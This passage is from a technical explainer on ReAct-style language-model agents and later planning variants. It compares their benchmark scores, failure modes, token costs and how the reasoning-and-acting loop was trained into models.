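|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Chain of thought | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Self-consistency, 21 chains | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| Actions only | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| ReAct, falling back on self-consistency | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| Self-consistency, falling back on ReAct | 34.2% | 64.6% |

ReAct did better than chain of thought on FEVER but slightly worse on HotpotQA, where even the standard prompt beat it. In a separate test on 500 random questions, PaLM with ReAct scored 29.4%, two points more than in the main comparison, so a different set of questions may be enough to erase the HotpotQA gap.

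FEVER suits a method that can look things up, because a true claim and a false one may differ only in a small detail. One claim was that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model accepted both parts. With ReAct, it searched for the film, found that it dates from 2007 and rejected the claim. Relying on search results could also cause errors. Asked whether Soyuz was part of the American space program, the model using ReAct looked up both names, found that neither text mentioned the other name and answered that there wasn't enough information, although the claim is false. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model correctly described Soyuz as Russian, but then drifted to the International Space Station and accepted the claim.

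The combined methods use a fixed rule to switch between looking things up and relying on the model's internal knowledge. In one, the harness runs ReAct first and switches to self-consistency if ReAct has no answer after seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER. In the other, it starts with self-consistency, sampling several chains of thought, and switches to ReAct if the most common answer gets less than half the votes. The better combination scored 35.1% on HotpotQA, less than two points above the 33.4% for self-consistency alone. On FEVER, the better combination added about four points.

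All of these prompts scored well below the best trained systems, which reached 67.5% on HotpotQA and 89.5% on FEVER. According to Yao and Cao (2022), in *ReAct*, a post on Google's research blog, those systems were trained on about 140,000 and 90,000 examples. ReAct used six and three examples, respectively. ReAct prompting also needed a large model. With the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM, it was the worst of the four basic prompting methods on HotpotQA, although ReAct ranked first after fine-tuning.

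### What went wrong in the failed runs

To find out why two such different methods had similar scores, Yao and colleagues read 200 HotpotQA trajectories. For each method, they took 50 that ended in a right answer and 50 that ended in a wrong one.

| Outcome | What the trajectory showed | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Correct reasoning and facts | 94% | 86% |
| Right answer | Made-up reasoning or facts | 6% | 14% |
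| Wrong answer | Faulty reasoning, including repetitive loops | 47% | 16% |
| Wrong answer | A search that returned nothing useful | 23% | not applicable |
| Wrong answer | Made-up reasoning or facts | 0% | 56% |
| Wrong answer | A correct answer in different words from the official one | 29% | 28% |

These percentages are shares of the right answers and of the wrong answers, not of all questions. They are rough, since 47% of 50 trajectories isn't a whole number, but the contrast is large. Hallucination, which means making false statements without any basis, caused more than half of the chain-of-thought failures in the sample and none of the ReAct failures. ReAct failed because of bad reasoning and bad searches.

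The scores also include right answers reached through unsound reasoning. If 86% of chain-of-thought successes were sound, the method answered about 25% of all the questions properly. For ReAct the figure is 94% of 27.4%, or about 26%, so chain of thought loses its small lead. One of ReAct's lucky successes was a question about which of two board games, *San Marco* or *About Time*, came out first. Its searches returned a district of Venice and a 2013 film instead of the games, but the model still concluded, correctly, that *San Marco* came first.

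More than a quarter of the answers marked wrong for each method were actually correct. In one case, chain-of-thought prompting gave the name of the television series *Psych*, but the official answer was a full sentence describing it as an American detective comedy-drama. Some official answers were also out of date. ReAct found a hotel's current size on the live web, which didn't match the older figure in HotpotQA.

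Yao and colleagues think ReAct's higher rate of reasoning errors results from its format. Alternating thoughts with actions and observations gives the model less freedom in how it builds an argument, and an unhelpful search result can disrupt its reasoning. They also found an error specific to ReAct, in which the model repeated the same thoughts and actions and couldn't get out of the loop. They suspected the cause was their decoding method, which always chose the most probable next token. Without random variation, a repeated context is likely to lead to a repeated action.

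The harness stopped each HotpotQA run after seven steps because longer runs rarely helped. Only 0.84% of the trajectories that ended in a correct answer took seven steps.

Dutta and Hsiao saw similar loops when they ran ReAct prompts in ALFWorld with small open-weight models, most of them with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some models kept trying to take an object from a place where it wasn't until they reached the 50-step limit. Others picked up the wrong object, such as a hand towel when the task called for a cloth, and spent the rest of the game trying to clean it and put it away. In 12-hour runs, success rates ranged from 8% for Llama 2 to 62% for an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2, though the models got through different numbers of games.

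### Best and average results in ALFWorld

Yao and colleagues evaluated ReAct on 134 ALFWorld games of six types, such as cleaning an object and putting it somewhere, or examining an object under a lamp. For each type they wrote three exemplars and put two in each prompt, which gives six possible prompts when order counts. They tested all six and compared them with action-only prompts made from the same exemplars.

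| Method | Average of six prompts | Best of six prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | not given | 45% |
| ReAct | 57% | 71% |
| ReAct with thoughts in the style of Inner Monologue | 48% | 53% |

BUTLER, an agent that had learned by imitating 100,000 expert trajectories for each type of task, scored 37% in the best of eight trials.

If someone tries six equally good prompts, the best of them will score above the average by luck alone. Yao and colleagues picked the best prompt by its score on the test games themselves, which someone with a new task can't do. The highest score, 71%, shows only what was possible with a fortunate choice of exemplars, so the average, 57%, is a better guide to what a ReAct prompt would have achieved.

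A fair comparison uses the same column for both methods, so ReAct's 71% should be compared with the action-only 45%. Comparing ReAct's average of 57% with that 45% understates ReAct's advantage, because the 45% comes from the best action-only prompt. The paper doesn't give an action-only average, but it reports that ReAct's success rate was between 33% and 90% higher in relative terms across the six matched comparisons, and 62% higher on average, which would put the action-only average at roughly 35%. Even the worst ReAct prompt, at 48%, did better than the best action-only prompt.

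The results for each type of task apparently come from whichever prompt did best on that type. Their simple average across the six types is 75% for ReAct and 64% for actions only, which narrows the gap from 26 points to about 11. So the thoughts helped, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on how the prompts are chosen.

The headline figure also doesn't show how much ReAct's success rate varied with the prompt. The rate ranged from 48% to 71% across prompts that differed only in the choice and order of their two exemplars.

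### The comparison with Inner Monologue

The closest earlier method was Inner Monologue, a 2022 system for robots that fed text about the environment back to a language model as the robot worked. Yao and colleagues argue that its "monologue" mostly described the current state and what remained to be done. To test whether richer thoughts made a difference, they rewrote the thoughts in their own ALFWorld exemplars to imitate that style. In these thoughts, the model could break down the current goal and name the current sub-goal, but it couldn't note that a sub-goal was complete, work out the next one, or use everyday knowledge to guess where an object might be.

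In the knife game, this version wrote that it needed to find "a clean knife". It found a knife, took it to the countertop and put it down without washing it. The task wasn't complete, so it tried to put the knife down again, and repeated the same thought and action until the end of the record. It had merged finding and cleaning into one step in its first thought, and never separated them in later ones.

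With the best prompts, ReAct scored 71% and the imitation 53%. On average, they scored 57% and 48%. The imitation did better on one of the six task types, cleaning, despite its failure with the knife. The comparison supports the view that the content of the thoughts matters, but the imitation also wrote thoughts more often, repeating its sub-goal before nearly every action. The comparison also tested only a style of thought inside ReAct's loop, not the original robot system.

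### Shopping on the web

WebShop is a simulated online store with 1.18 million real products. The agent receives an instruction, such as to buy a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for less than $140, and has to search, open product pages, choose options and buy a product. With one exemplar in the prompt, PaLM met every requirement in 40.0% of 500 test instructions using ReAct, and in 30.1% using actions only. The best agent that had learned from human demonstrations reached 29.1%, and human experts reached 59.6%. The experts looked at many more products and reworded their searches more often than the agents did.

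In one shopping task, the agents had to buy a pack of 16 apple-cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for under $50. The action-only agent opened the first search result, a strawberry-banana pack of 100 for $85, and bought it. The ReAct agent compared the first three results in a thought, rejected the strawberry-banana pack and opened a page for banana crisps that also came in apple cinnamon. In its next thought, it judged the pack of 6 suitable, but it then selected the pack of 16, and the purchase earned full marks.

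How well ReAct worked also depended on the model. The project's code page, *ReAct Prompting*, lists results for a version of GPT-3 that scored higher than PaLM on ALFWorld (78.4% against 70.9%) and slightly higher on HotpotQA, but lower on WebShop (35.8% against 40%) and FEVER.

Trained agents have since scored much higher. *BLPO* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, November 2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model with only 7 billion parameters using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's parameters to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The trained model reached 97.1% in ALFWorld (93.0% on games unlike those in its training) and 79.4% on WebShop. Prompting the same model with ReAct instead gave 31.2% and 19.5%. *Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained that model in another way and reports 96.1% and 82.6%. In its breakdown of the prompted results, ReAct scored 48.5% on tasks with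 one object to move and 17.6% on tasks with two.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare, however. Both 2026 papers list GPT-4o, a far stronger model than GPT-3, at 48.0% on ALFWorld. GPT-3 scored 78.4% in 2022 with two exemplars for the exact type of task, so the test conditions probably differed considerably.

### Editing an agent's thoughts

Because a ReAct agent's later actions depend on its earlier thoughts, a person can redirect it by editing those thoughts. Yao and colleagues tried this on an ALFWorld run that had failed after a false statement in the 17th step. They deleted that statement, let the agent continue, and added hints to another thought at the 23rd step. The agent then completed the task.

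Two edits to the agent's thoughts replaced what could have been dozens of typed commands. This would be difficult with an action-only agent, since changing one or two actions in its history may not affect how it chooses the rest. Editing a thought can change the agent's stated beliefs about where things are, its plan or its way of reasoning. But this was a single demonstration, and Yao and colleagues left a systematic study for later, so it isn't clear how often such edits work or how skilled the editor has to be.

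Some current agents don't let users open and edit the model's original reasoning. In Codex, as Bolin describes it, the harness receives the reasoning as a readable summary and an encrypted block. The harness sends the block back with the next request, and OpenAI's server decrypts it. A user can still correct the agent by adding a new message.

### The cost of rereading the context

Every pass through the loop calls the model again, with the whole context as its input. Suppose the context is *m* tokens long at the first step and grows by *m* tokens with each step after that. The model reads *m* tokens at step 1, 2*m* at step 2 and *nm* at step *n*, which makes

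*m* + 2*m* + … + *nm* = *m* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2

tokens in total. For 50 steps of 1,000 tokens, this comes to 1,000 × 1,275, or 1.275 million tokens, although the context is only 50,000 tokens long at the end. With 100 steps the total is 5.05 million, about four times as much for twice the steps. Exemplars make matters worse because they sit at the start of the context and the model reads them at every step. Yao and colleagues also note that complex tasks may need more exemplars than a model's context can hold.

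In practice, much of this rereading takes little computation. A provider can store the results of processing the beginning of a context and reuse them as long as that part stays exactly the same, a technique called prefix caching. Codex takes advantage of this by only adding to the end of the context. If the user switches to another folder during a run, for example, the harness adds a message about the change and leaves the earlier description in place. Bolin writes that the amount of data Codex sends still grows with the square of the number of steps, but that the computation needed to run the model grows only in proportion to the number of steps when the cache is working.

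Cached tokens aren't free, though. If they cost a tenth of the normal price, the 50-step run pays full price for 50,000 new tokens and a tenth for the other 1.225 million. The run then costs as much as 172,500 full-price tokens, about a seventh of the cost without a cache. *TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) found almost the same ratio by applying such prices to 600 published runs of coding agents. With near-ideal caching, 98.6% of the tokens these agents read would come from the cache, and ignoring this would overstate the cost by a factor of about seven.

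Kumar also found that the number of steps explained 84% of the variation in cost between runs (measured on a logarithmic scale), while the average size of the observations explained only 4%. The typical observation was short, at 118 to 286 tokens depending on the model and harness, but the typical run had 60 to 134 steps. Part of this link is automatic because every step adds to the cost. Kumar doesn't show that agents could skip steps and still succeed as often.

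Shortening the context to save money can end up costing more. As *Context Has a Price* (2026) explains, changing an earlier part of a prompt makes the cache useless from that point on, so everything after it is charged at full price. Editing a thought from the 17th step would have the same effect. Agents that rearrange their context at every step get almost no benefit from caching. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), such agents could reuse 1% or less of their context.

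The repetition that Yao and colleagues saw in 2022 still adds to the cost of running agents. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 real software problems. Input accounted for most of the cost, even with caching. The most expensive run on a problem cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest, but accuracy stopped improving after the second-cheapest. In the expensive runs, agents much more often reopened or re-edited the same files. For several of the costlier models, such repeats made up around half of all file actions. The models also used more tokens on problems that none of them solved than on problems that all of them solved, perhaps because they could not reliably recognise when to stop.

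## Variants that change when and by whom the plan is written

A chain of thought can't respond to the results of actions. A ReAct agent sees every result, but it needs a model call for each step and may lose track of its goal. Later methods change when the model writes the plan, how many plans it considers, or how separate model calls divide the work.

### Writing the plan first

*Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (2023) introduced a zero-shot method to reduce three kinds of mistake that models make when prompted with "Let's think step by step": calculation errors, missing steps and misunderstandings of the problem. The prompt asks the model to divide the task into subtasks and then carry them out in order. In the cheerleading problem, the plan might be to find Jill's hours for the year and then multiply them by the hourly rate. With that plan in its context, the model should be less likely to start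 by multiplying the weekly hours by the rate, as LaMDA did.

A more detailed version of the prompt beat earlier zero-shot prompts across ten datasets. On several arithmetic datasets, it roughly matched few-shot chain-of-thought prompting without using examples. The model writes the plan and the solution in one response, so the method needs no extra calls but also brings in no new information.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ReWOO*, combined a plan written in advance with tools. The difficulty is that one tool call often needs the result of another, which doesn't exist yet when the model writes the plan. ReWOO, short for "reasoning without observation", fills these gaps with placeholders named #E1, #E2 and so on, where E stands for evidence. It has three stages:

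1. The planner, a call to the language model, writes every step and its tool call. A tool call can contain placeholders from earlier steps.
2. The worker runs the tool calls and replaces each placeholder with the real result.
3. The solver, another call to the model, reads the question, the plan and the evidence, and writes the answer.

For the question about the Colorado orogeny, a plan could look like this:

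| Plan | Tool call |
|---|---|
| Look up the orogeny | #E1 = Wikipedia[Colorado orogeny] |
| Find the area its eastern sector reaches | #E2 = LLM[Which area does the eastern sector extend into, given #E1?] |
| Look up that area | #E3 = Wikipedia[#E2] |
| Find its elevation | #E4 = LLM[What is the elevation range, given #E3?] |

To see what this saves, let the instructions, exemplars and question have *C*, *S* and *Q* tokens, and let each of *k* steps add *d* tokens. A ReAct agent reads

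*k*(*C* + *S* + *Q*) + *d* · *k*(*k* − 1)/2

tokens in total, while ReWOO's planner and solver together read about

2*C* + *S* + 2*Q* + *kd*.

With 250 tokens of instructions, 1,200 of exemplars, a 50-token question and five steps of 150 tokens each, the total is 9,000 tokens for ReAct and 2,550 for ReWOO. With ReWOO, the main model runs twice instead of five times, although some plans, including this one, also call a language model as a tool.

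Xu and colleagues counted every token at full price. If rereading cached text costs a tenth as much, the ReAct run in this example costs the same as 2,790 full-price tokens, and most of ReWOO's saving disappears, though it would still need fewer calls.

The ReWOO paper compared the methods on gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, with the same tools and exemplar questions. On HotpotQA, ReWOO used 1,986 tokens per question against ReAct's 9,795. Its accuracy was slightly higher when GPT-4 judged the answers (42.4% against 40.8%) and slightly lower when answers had to match exactly (30.4% against 32.2%). Over six public test sets, it used 64% fewer tokens and was 2.6 points more accurate on average. (The paper's text gives a gain of 4.4 points, which is close to the relative improvement.) But ReWOO sometimes beat ReAct while doing worse than the model did by answering directly. On TriviaQA, the model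 scored 80.6% by answering directly, 66.6% with ReWOO and 59.4% with ReAct.

Writing the plan first means the agent can't change it later. In the original run, the ReAct agent chose new actions to deal with an incomplete extract and an ambiguous name. ReWOO's Wikipedia tool works the same way as ReAct's search, so ReWOO would have the same problems, but its plan has no step for handling either. The solver is prompted to use the evidence "with caution", so it may fall back on what the model learned in training, but it can't run another search.

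### Searching among partial plans

A model that writes a single plan may never recover from a bad first step. Self-consistency samples many chains, but compares only their final answers. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, had the model compare partial solutions instead, so that it could drop the bad ones early. A "thought" here is one piece of a solution, such as a line of a calculation. The basic procedure is:

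1. Propose several possible next thoughts.
2. Ask the model to score each resulting partial solution by how promising it looks.
3. Keep the best few and discard the rest.
4. Extend each of the kept ones in the same way, until the solutions are complete.

Another version follows the most promising branch until its score falls too low, then goes back and tries a different one. In both versions, the model proposes and scores while ordinary code runs the search.

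The main test was the Game of 24, in which a player has to make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution starts with 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Next comes 10 − 4 = 6, leaving 4 and 6, and finally 4 × 6 = 24. The model rated each partial solution three times as sure, maybe or impossible. These are GPT-4's results on 100 fairly hard games:

| Method | Games solved |
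|---|---|
| Answer only | 7.3% |
| Chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Self-consistency, 100 chains | 9.0% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping 1 partial solution | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping 5 | 74% |

About 60% of the chains of thought had failed after the first step. Keeping only one partial solution raised the score to 45%, so much of the benefit came from comparing several possible steps before choosing one. Sampling more chains was less effective. Chain of thought reached only 49% even when Yao and colleagues counted a game as solved if any of 100 chains was right.

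The amount of computation depends on the number of steps, the number of continuations generated for each partial plan, and the number of partial plans kept after each step. The three-block problem takes six actions, and at most three actions are possible in any state. Suppose the model generates three continuations for each partial plan and keeps two partial plans after each step. The first step extends only the starting state, so it produces 3 continuations. Each of the next five steps extends two partial plans and produces 2 × 3 = 6, for a total of 3 + 5 × 6 = 33. Keeping every partial plan would require 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729 = 1,092 continuations.

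If one call produces all the proposals for a prefix, the 33 proposals take 11 calls. Scoring each proposal three times, as in the Game of 24, takes another 99 calls. The total is 110, compared with one call for a chain of thought.

Discarding prefixes is also risky. Once C is on the table, the possible actions are to pick up A, B or C. A search that keeps two of these can retain both the tempting choice, A, and the right one, B. But if the model scores B lowest, the search discards it and can no longer find the six-step plan. The model also has to predict each action's effect without carrying it out, which is easy when the state is a list of remaining numbers but much harder when it is a website the agent hasn't opened.

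### Reviewing the work

Self-Refine and Reflexion, both from 2023, add a review by the model itself. In Self-Refine, the model writes a draft, criticises it and writes a revision. Reflexion reviews a whole attempt at a task:

1. A ReAct agent attempts the task.
2. An evaluator judges whether the attempt succeeded.
3. If it judges that the attempt failed, the model writes advice on what to do differently.
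4. The agent tries again with the advice in its context.

Without outside feedback, both methods depend on the model's ability to recognise its own errors. Suppose an agent gets 60 of 100 tasks right, and its reviewer rejects 20 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones. If 30% of the 30 revisions are right, the agent gains 9 right answers and loses 10, ending at 59. A review helps only if the share of revisions that are right is higher than the share of rejected answers that were already right.

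Reliable feedback makes revision much easier. In the Game of 24, Yao and colleagues let GPT-4 revise a wrong answer up to ten times, with a program checking each equation. GPT-4 solved 27% of the games, compared with 7.3% without revision. *DeReAct* (Vohra, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that self-correction is unreliable without such outside feedback.

Applying Self-Refine to each action of a ReAct agent has also given mixed results. In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), this added two model calls per action. Across two OpenAI models and two kinds of puzzle, it raised the success rate in two of the four model-puzzle combinations and lowered it in the other two.

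*Reason-Plan-ReAct* (Molinari and Ciravegna, 2026) tested Reflexion on ten sets of questions, allowing up to three reflections. Reflexion's average accuracy was lower than plain ReAct's on eight of them. Retrying only wrong answers can't turn right answers into wrong ones, so the evaluator probably rejected some right answers.

Language models are also poor at judging beforehand whether they can complete a task. Sypherd therefore recommends evaluating each step after the agent carries it out.

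### A planner that supervises a ReAct agent

A ReAct agent keeps its goal, reasoning and tool results in one context, where failed calls and long outputs can distract it from the plan. Molinari and Ciravegna gave the planning and the tool use to separate agents:

1. The planner, a reasoning model, reads the task and writes one sub-question.
2. The executor works on the sub-question in its own ReAct loop, choosing tools and correcting failed calls.
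3. The executor returns its result, and the planner writes the next sub-question or changes the plan.

The planner's context therefore stays free of failed tool calls. The executor's context is partly protected too, because the executor sees only the first 100 tokens of a database query's output. If the output is longer, the system stores all of it in a variable for analysis with Python.

They tested this on ToolQA, whose questions require tools such as database queries and Python code, using six reasoning models with downloadable weights. The two smallest, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, did badly with either method. These are the average accuracies for the other four, which had 14 to 120 billion:

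| Subject | Easy, ReAct | Easy, with planner | Hard, ReAct | Hard, with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | 61% | 69% | 22% | 26% |
| Coffee | 55% | 66% | 8% | 27% |
| Flights | 47% | 34% | 13% | 10% |
| Research papers | 9% | 7% | 13% | 19% |
| Yelp | 63% | 52% | 40% | 25% |
| Average | 47% | 46% | 19% | 21% |

The planner helped on three of the five hard sets and two of the five easy ones. Without the coffee questions, ReAct would lead on the hard sets by 22% to 20%. Molinari and Ciravegna argue that the planner helps most when the prompt has no examples from the subject. The hard results fit this explanation better than the easy ones do, because on the hard questions ReAct led only on flights and Yelp, the two subjects with examples.

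Each comparison used the same model and adapted the same examples for both methods, but the rest of the setup differed. ReAct was limited to 20 steps. The planner was limited to 10 steps and the executor to 10 per sub-question, so together they could take up to 100.

Molinari and Ciravegna raised ReAct's step limit from 20 to 100 to test whether it had failed only because it ran out of steps. They used gpt-oss-20b, the model that had reached the limit most often, and reran only the questions that the planner version had solved and ReAct had failed by running out of steps. ReAct's accuracy rose by an average of 4.8 points. In the reruns that still failed, it followed a wrong path, gave a wrong answer or reached the new limit.

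That gain is larger than it sounds, since ReAct's average accuracy with this model was only about 9%. But the planner version scored about 24%, so a shortage of steps explains only part of the gap. The test doesn't show that the planner explains the rest, because the new system also shortened long outputs. The test also left out questions that neither method had solved, some of which ReAct might have solved with more steps.

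### Getting the planner and actor to agree

When one agent plans and another acts, they can interpret the same situation differently. Li and colleagues give an example from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. The planner told the actor to go left and then up to stand beside a box, and correctly described the box as directly above the player. The actor thought the space above was empty floor, moved up and pushed the box against a wall.

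Their method, Consistent Plan-Act, looks for such disagreements before the actor moves:

1. The planner proposes a short-term goal and the actor proposes an action. Each also fills in the same form about the current state, such as what is in each neighbouring square.
2. A program compares the two forms.
3. If they differ, the program pauses the game and shows both agents the entries in dispute. They look at the image again and can revise their forms, the goal or the action, for up to three rounds.
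4. The game continues with the actor's latest reply.

In the Sokoban example, the actor looked again, noticed the box and withdrew its move.

Li and colleagues found disagreements between planner and actor in 85% of the failed runs they analysed, but this doesn't show that the disagreements caused the failures. In Sokoban, GPT-5.6-sol as planner and the weaker GPT-5.6-terra as actor disagreed at about 57% of handoffs. At that rate, a run with three independent handoffs has a 92% chance of at least one disagreement, whether it succeeds or fails. An experiment that gave both agents correct facts about the state provides better evidence. Disagreements fell from 61.9% to 7.3% of handoffs, and the success rate rose from 47.2% to 84.1%, but the agents may have benefited as much from having correct facts as from agreeing.

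The paper's main result is on MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with tasks such as unlocking a door. With the same pair of models, the method raised the success rate from 38.6% for an ordinary planner and actor to 54.4%, but GPT-5.6-sol alone scored 54.5% with plain ReAct. Across four pairs of models and four kinds of game, the stronger model alone matched or beat the pair in 15 of 16 comparisons. It also needed fewer calls, averaging 14 per game against the pair's 33.

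The method looks better when one model plays both roles:

| Method | GPT-5.6-sol, Sokoban | GPT-5.6-sol, MiniGrid | GPT-5.6-terra, Sokoban | GPT-5.6-terra, MiniGrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 83.8% | 54.5% | 66.2% | 31.4% |
| Self-Refine | 86.5% | 51.2% | 64.1% | 47.4% |
| Planner and actor | 79.4% | 53.1% | 67.0% | 41.7% |
| The same, with forms but no correction | 82.8% | 57.7% | 65.5% | 45.3% |
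| Consistent Plan-Act | 92.1% | 62.6% | 80.5% | 51.4% |

These comparisons use the same model but different prompts. Dividing the roles did little for GPT-5.6-sol, and filling in forms helped only modestly. The largest gains in Sokoban came from acting on the two agents' disagreements. Both agents can make the same mistake, though, so agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy.

Li and colleagues also switched off the models' built-in reasoning in the games, so the gains may differ with it on. In a test of 361 desktop computer tasks, Consistent Plan-Act's completion rate was only 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points higher than the better of ReAct and an ordinary planner and actor.

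### A separate critic and context manager

In plain ReAct, the model that proposes an action also decides when the task is finished. Vohra and colleagues put both decisions under the control of other model calls. Their system, DeReAct, works as follows:

1. The main agent proposes an action, using an ordinary ReAct prompt.
2. A critic checks the action for errors such as invalid syntax. If it rejects the action, the agent gets an explanation and tries again.
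3. After each action that runs, a context manager rewrites a summary of the state. It includes only facts that the environment supports and leaves out the agent's own reasoning.
4. The run ends successfully only when the context manager finds enough evidence that the task is complete.

They tested DeReAct on the 165 validation questions of GAIA, a benchmark that requires research and reasoning, and on 489 real software issues from SWE-bench Verified. The figures are average success rates for a single attempt:

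| Main model | GAIA, ReAct | GAIA, DeReAct | SWE-bench, ReAct | SWE-bench, DeReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 34.9% | 41.4% | 37.0% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.3% | 54.5% | 48.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.6% | 62.6% | 65.9% | 65.6% |

The weaker models gained the most, and Opus gained almost nothing. The comparison keeps the main agent's model and ReAct prompt the same, but the critic and context manager are always Claude models. Qwen's improvement may therefore come partly from Claude's abilities, and might not appear if Qwen reviewed its own work.

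A weak reviewer can also make a strong agent worse. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 managed the context for Opus on GAIA, with the same length of history as in the main test, it rejected 96% of proposed final answers and accuracy fell by 5 points. With Opus in both roles, accuracy was about the same as ReAct's, but the answers had better support. The share of runs in which the agent admitted to guessing fell from 21.0% to 15.1%, according to another Claude model that read them.

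On GAIA, DeReAct's extra checks raised Qwen's average cost per run from $0.02 to $3.67, mostly because of some very long runs. Sonnet with plain ReAct cost $0.57 and was more accurate. In all four possible comparisons, the next stronger model with plain ReAct gave better results than the weaker model with DeReAct, and in three it was also cheaper. These costs leave out caching discounts, which would favour ReAct further.

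## From prompt to training: how the loop was built into models

In every method described so far, the planning procedure came from the prompt or from the code around the model. Developers have since trained much of that procedure into the models. A current model can reason, call a tool, read the result and reason again without any examples in the prompt.

### Fine-tuning on ReAct trajectories

The ReAct paper already contained evidence that training could replace examples in the prompt. When used as a prompting method, ReAct performed worst of the four basic methods on HotpotQA with the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM. Yao and colleagues thought this was because it is difficult to learn both reasoning and acting from a few examples. They then fine-tuned the two models, changing their parameters through further training on a narrow set of examples.

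The training examples were 3,000 trajectories from ReAct prompting that ended in a correct answer. The models learned to write the whole trajectory, including its thoughts and actions, from the question alone. Yao and colleagues also trained models on correct outputs from each of the other three methods.

After fine-tuning on 3,000 examples, ReAct was the best of the four methods on this task at both model sizes. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 540-billion-parameter model.

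Fine-tuning on actions without thoughts also worked far better than fine-tuning on plain answers or chains of thought, so much of the gain came from learning to use Wikipedia. Yao and colleagues argue that answers and chains of thought mostly teach a model to memorise facts, some of them false, while trajectories teach it to look facts up. This fits their training runs, in which the two methods that used Wikipedia generally improved with more training and the other two soon got worse.

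Selecting trajectories by their answers keeps some that contain bad reasoning. In the sample Yao and colleagues read, 6% of ReAct's correct answers relied on made-up reasoning or facts. At that rate, about 180 of the 3,000 training trajectories would have had the same fault.

### Keeping the reasoning that worked

Yao and colleagues compare their approach to STaR, a 2022 method for training a model on its own reasoning. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, present it as an early step in moving chain of thought from prompts into training. It repeats three steps:

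1. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer for each training question.
2. A program keeps the chains that lead to the right answer and discards the rest.
3. Fine-tuning on the kept chains produces a new model, which starts again at step 1.

STaR needs questions with known answers, but nobody has to write out the reasoning for each one. In the self-consistency example about apples, it would keep the two chains that reached 9 and discard the other three. It would also keep LaMDA's chain about the 36 penguins, which reached the right answer only by luck.

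### Rewarding outcomes

Reasoning models come from applying this idea on a much larger scale with reinforcement learning. The model writes a long chain of thought, a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. According to Puduppully and colleagues, training rewarded DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for right answers and the correct output format, without scoring the content of its reasoning. Kimi K1.5, another Chinese model, also learned largely from whether its final answers were right.

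Suppose a model tries a question eight times and succeeds three times. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward is 0.375. Training makes the tokens in each successful attempt more likely, because its reward is 0.625 above the average, and the tokens in each failed attempt less likely, because its reward is 0.375 below. DeepSeek's method also rescales these differences. If all eight attempts get the same reward, the question has no effect on the model. STaR, by contrast, learns only from the successes.

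Developers do not have to specify a way of reasoning for this training to work. If the model succeeds more often when it checks its arithmetic, it will learn to check more often.

Agents are harder to train this way because one run can contain thousands of actions, and a single reward at the end gives little indication of which ones helped. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report by the developer MiniMax on its M2 models, describes a reward with three parts:

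*r*ₜ = α · *process*ₜ + β · *speed*ₜ + *performance*ₜ

The process part penalises malformed tool calls and mixed languages, and rewards well-structured reasoning. The speed part is higher when the run takes less time than a reference run, which encourages the model to call several tools in parallel. The performance part measures success at the task, and the constants α and β set the weight of the other two. An action at step *t* in a run of *n* steps then gets credit for

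*Â*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *r*ₜ₊₁ + … + *r*ₙ − *B*,

where *B* is a baseline, much like the average in the example above. The sum starts at step *t* because an action can't affect rewards that came before it.

Before this stage, MiniMax fine-tuned the model on trajectories that already alternated reasoning with actions and observations, keeping only those that passed task-specific checks, such as software tests. This resembles the fine-tuning in the ReAct paper on a far larger scale, although stronger models wrote some of MiniMax's trajectories.

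### An agent turn in 2026

Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows*, a page of developer documentation, gives a simple example in which a user asks about the weather in Paris:

1. The harness sends Claude the question and a description of a weather tool.
2. Claude returns a block of reasoning, called a thinking block, and a separate block with the tool call. The call has an identifier and fields for the tool's inputs.
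3. The harness runs the tool and sends back the result, 88°F, with the same identifier. It also returns Claude's earlier blocks exactly as it received them.
4. Claude can write another thinking block before it answers that the temperature in Paris is 88°F (31°C).

These blocks correspond to ReAct's thought, action and observation, but the harness no longer has to find an action such as `search[High Plains]` in prose. A structured tool call has labelled fields that ordinary code can read directly. The model learns this format in training, which is why MiniMax penalises malformed calls. The prompt therefore only needs to describe each tool.

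Developers can also adjust the reasoning with a setting instead of a sentence in the prompt. OpenAI offers an effort parameter with values from "none" to "max", though each model supports only some of them. Claude Opus 5.5 uses what Anthropic calls adaptive thinking by default and doesn't accept a fixed token budget for thinking.

### Interleaved thinking

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* uses the term interleaved thinking for a trajectory of the form

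τ = (*r*₁, *a*₁, *o*₁, *r*₂, *a*₂, *o*₂, …, *r*ₙ, *a*ₙ, *o*ₙ),

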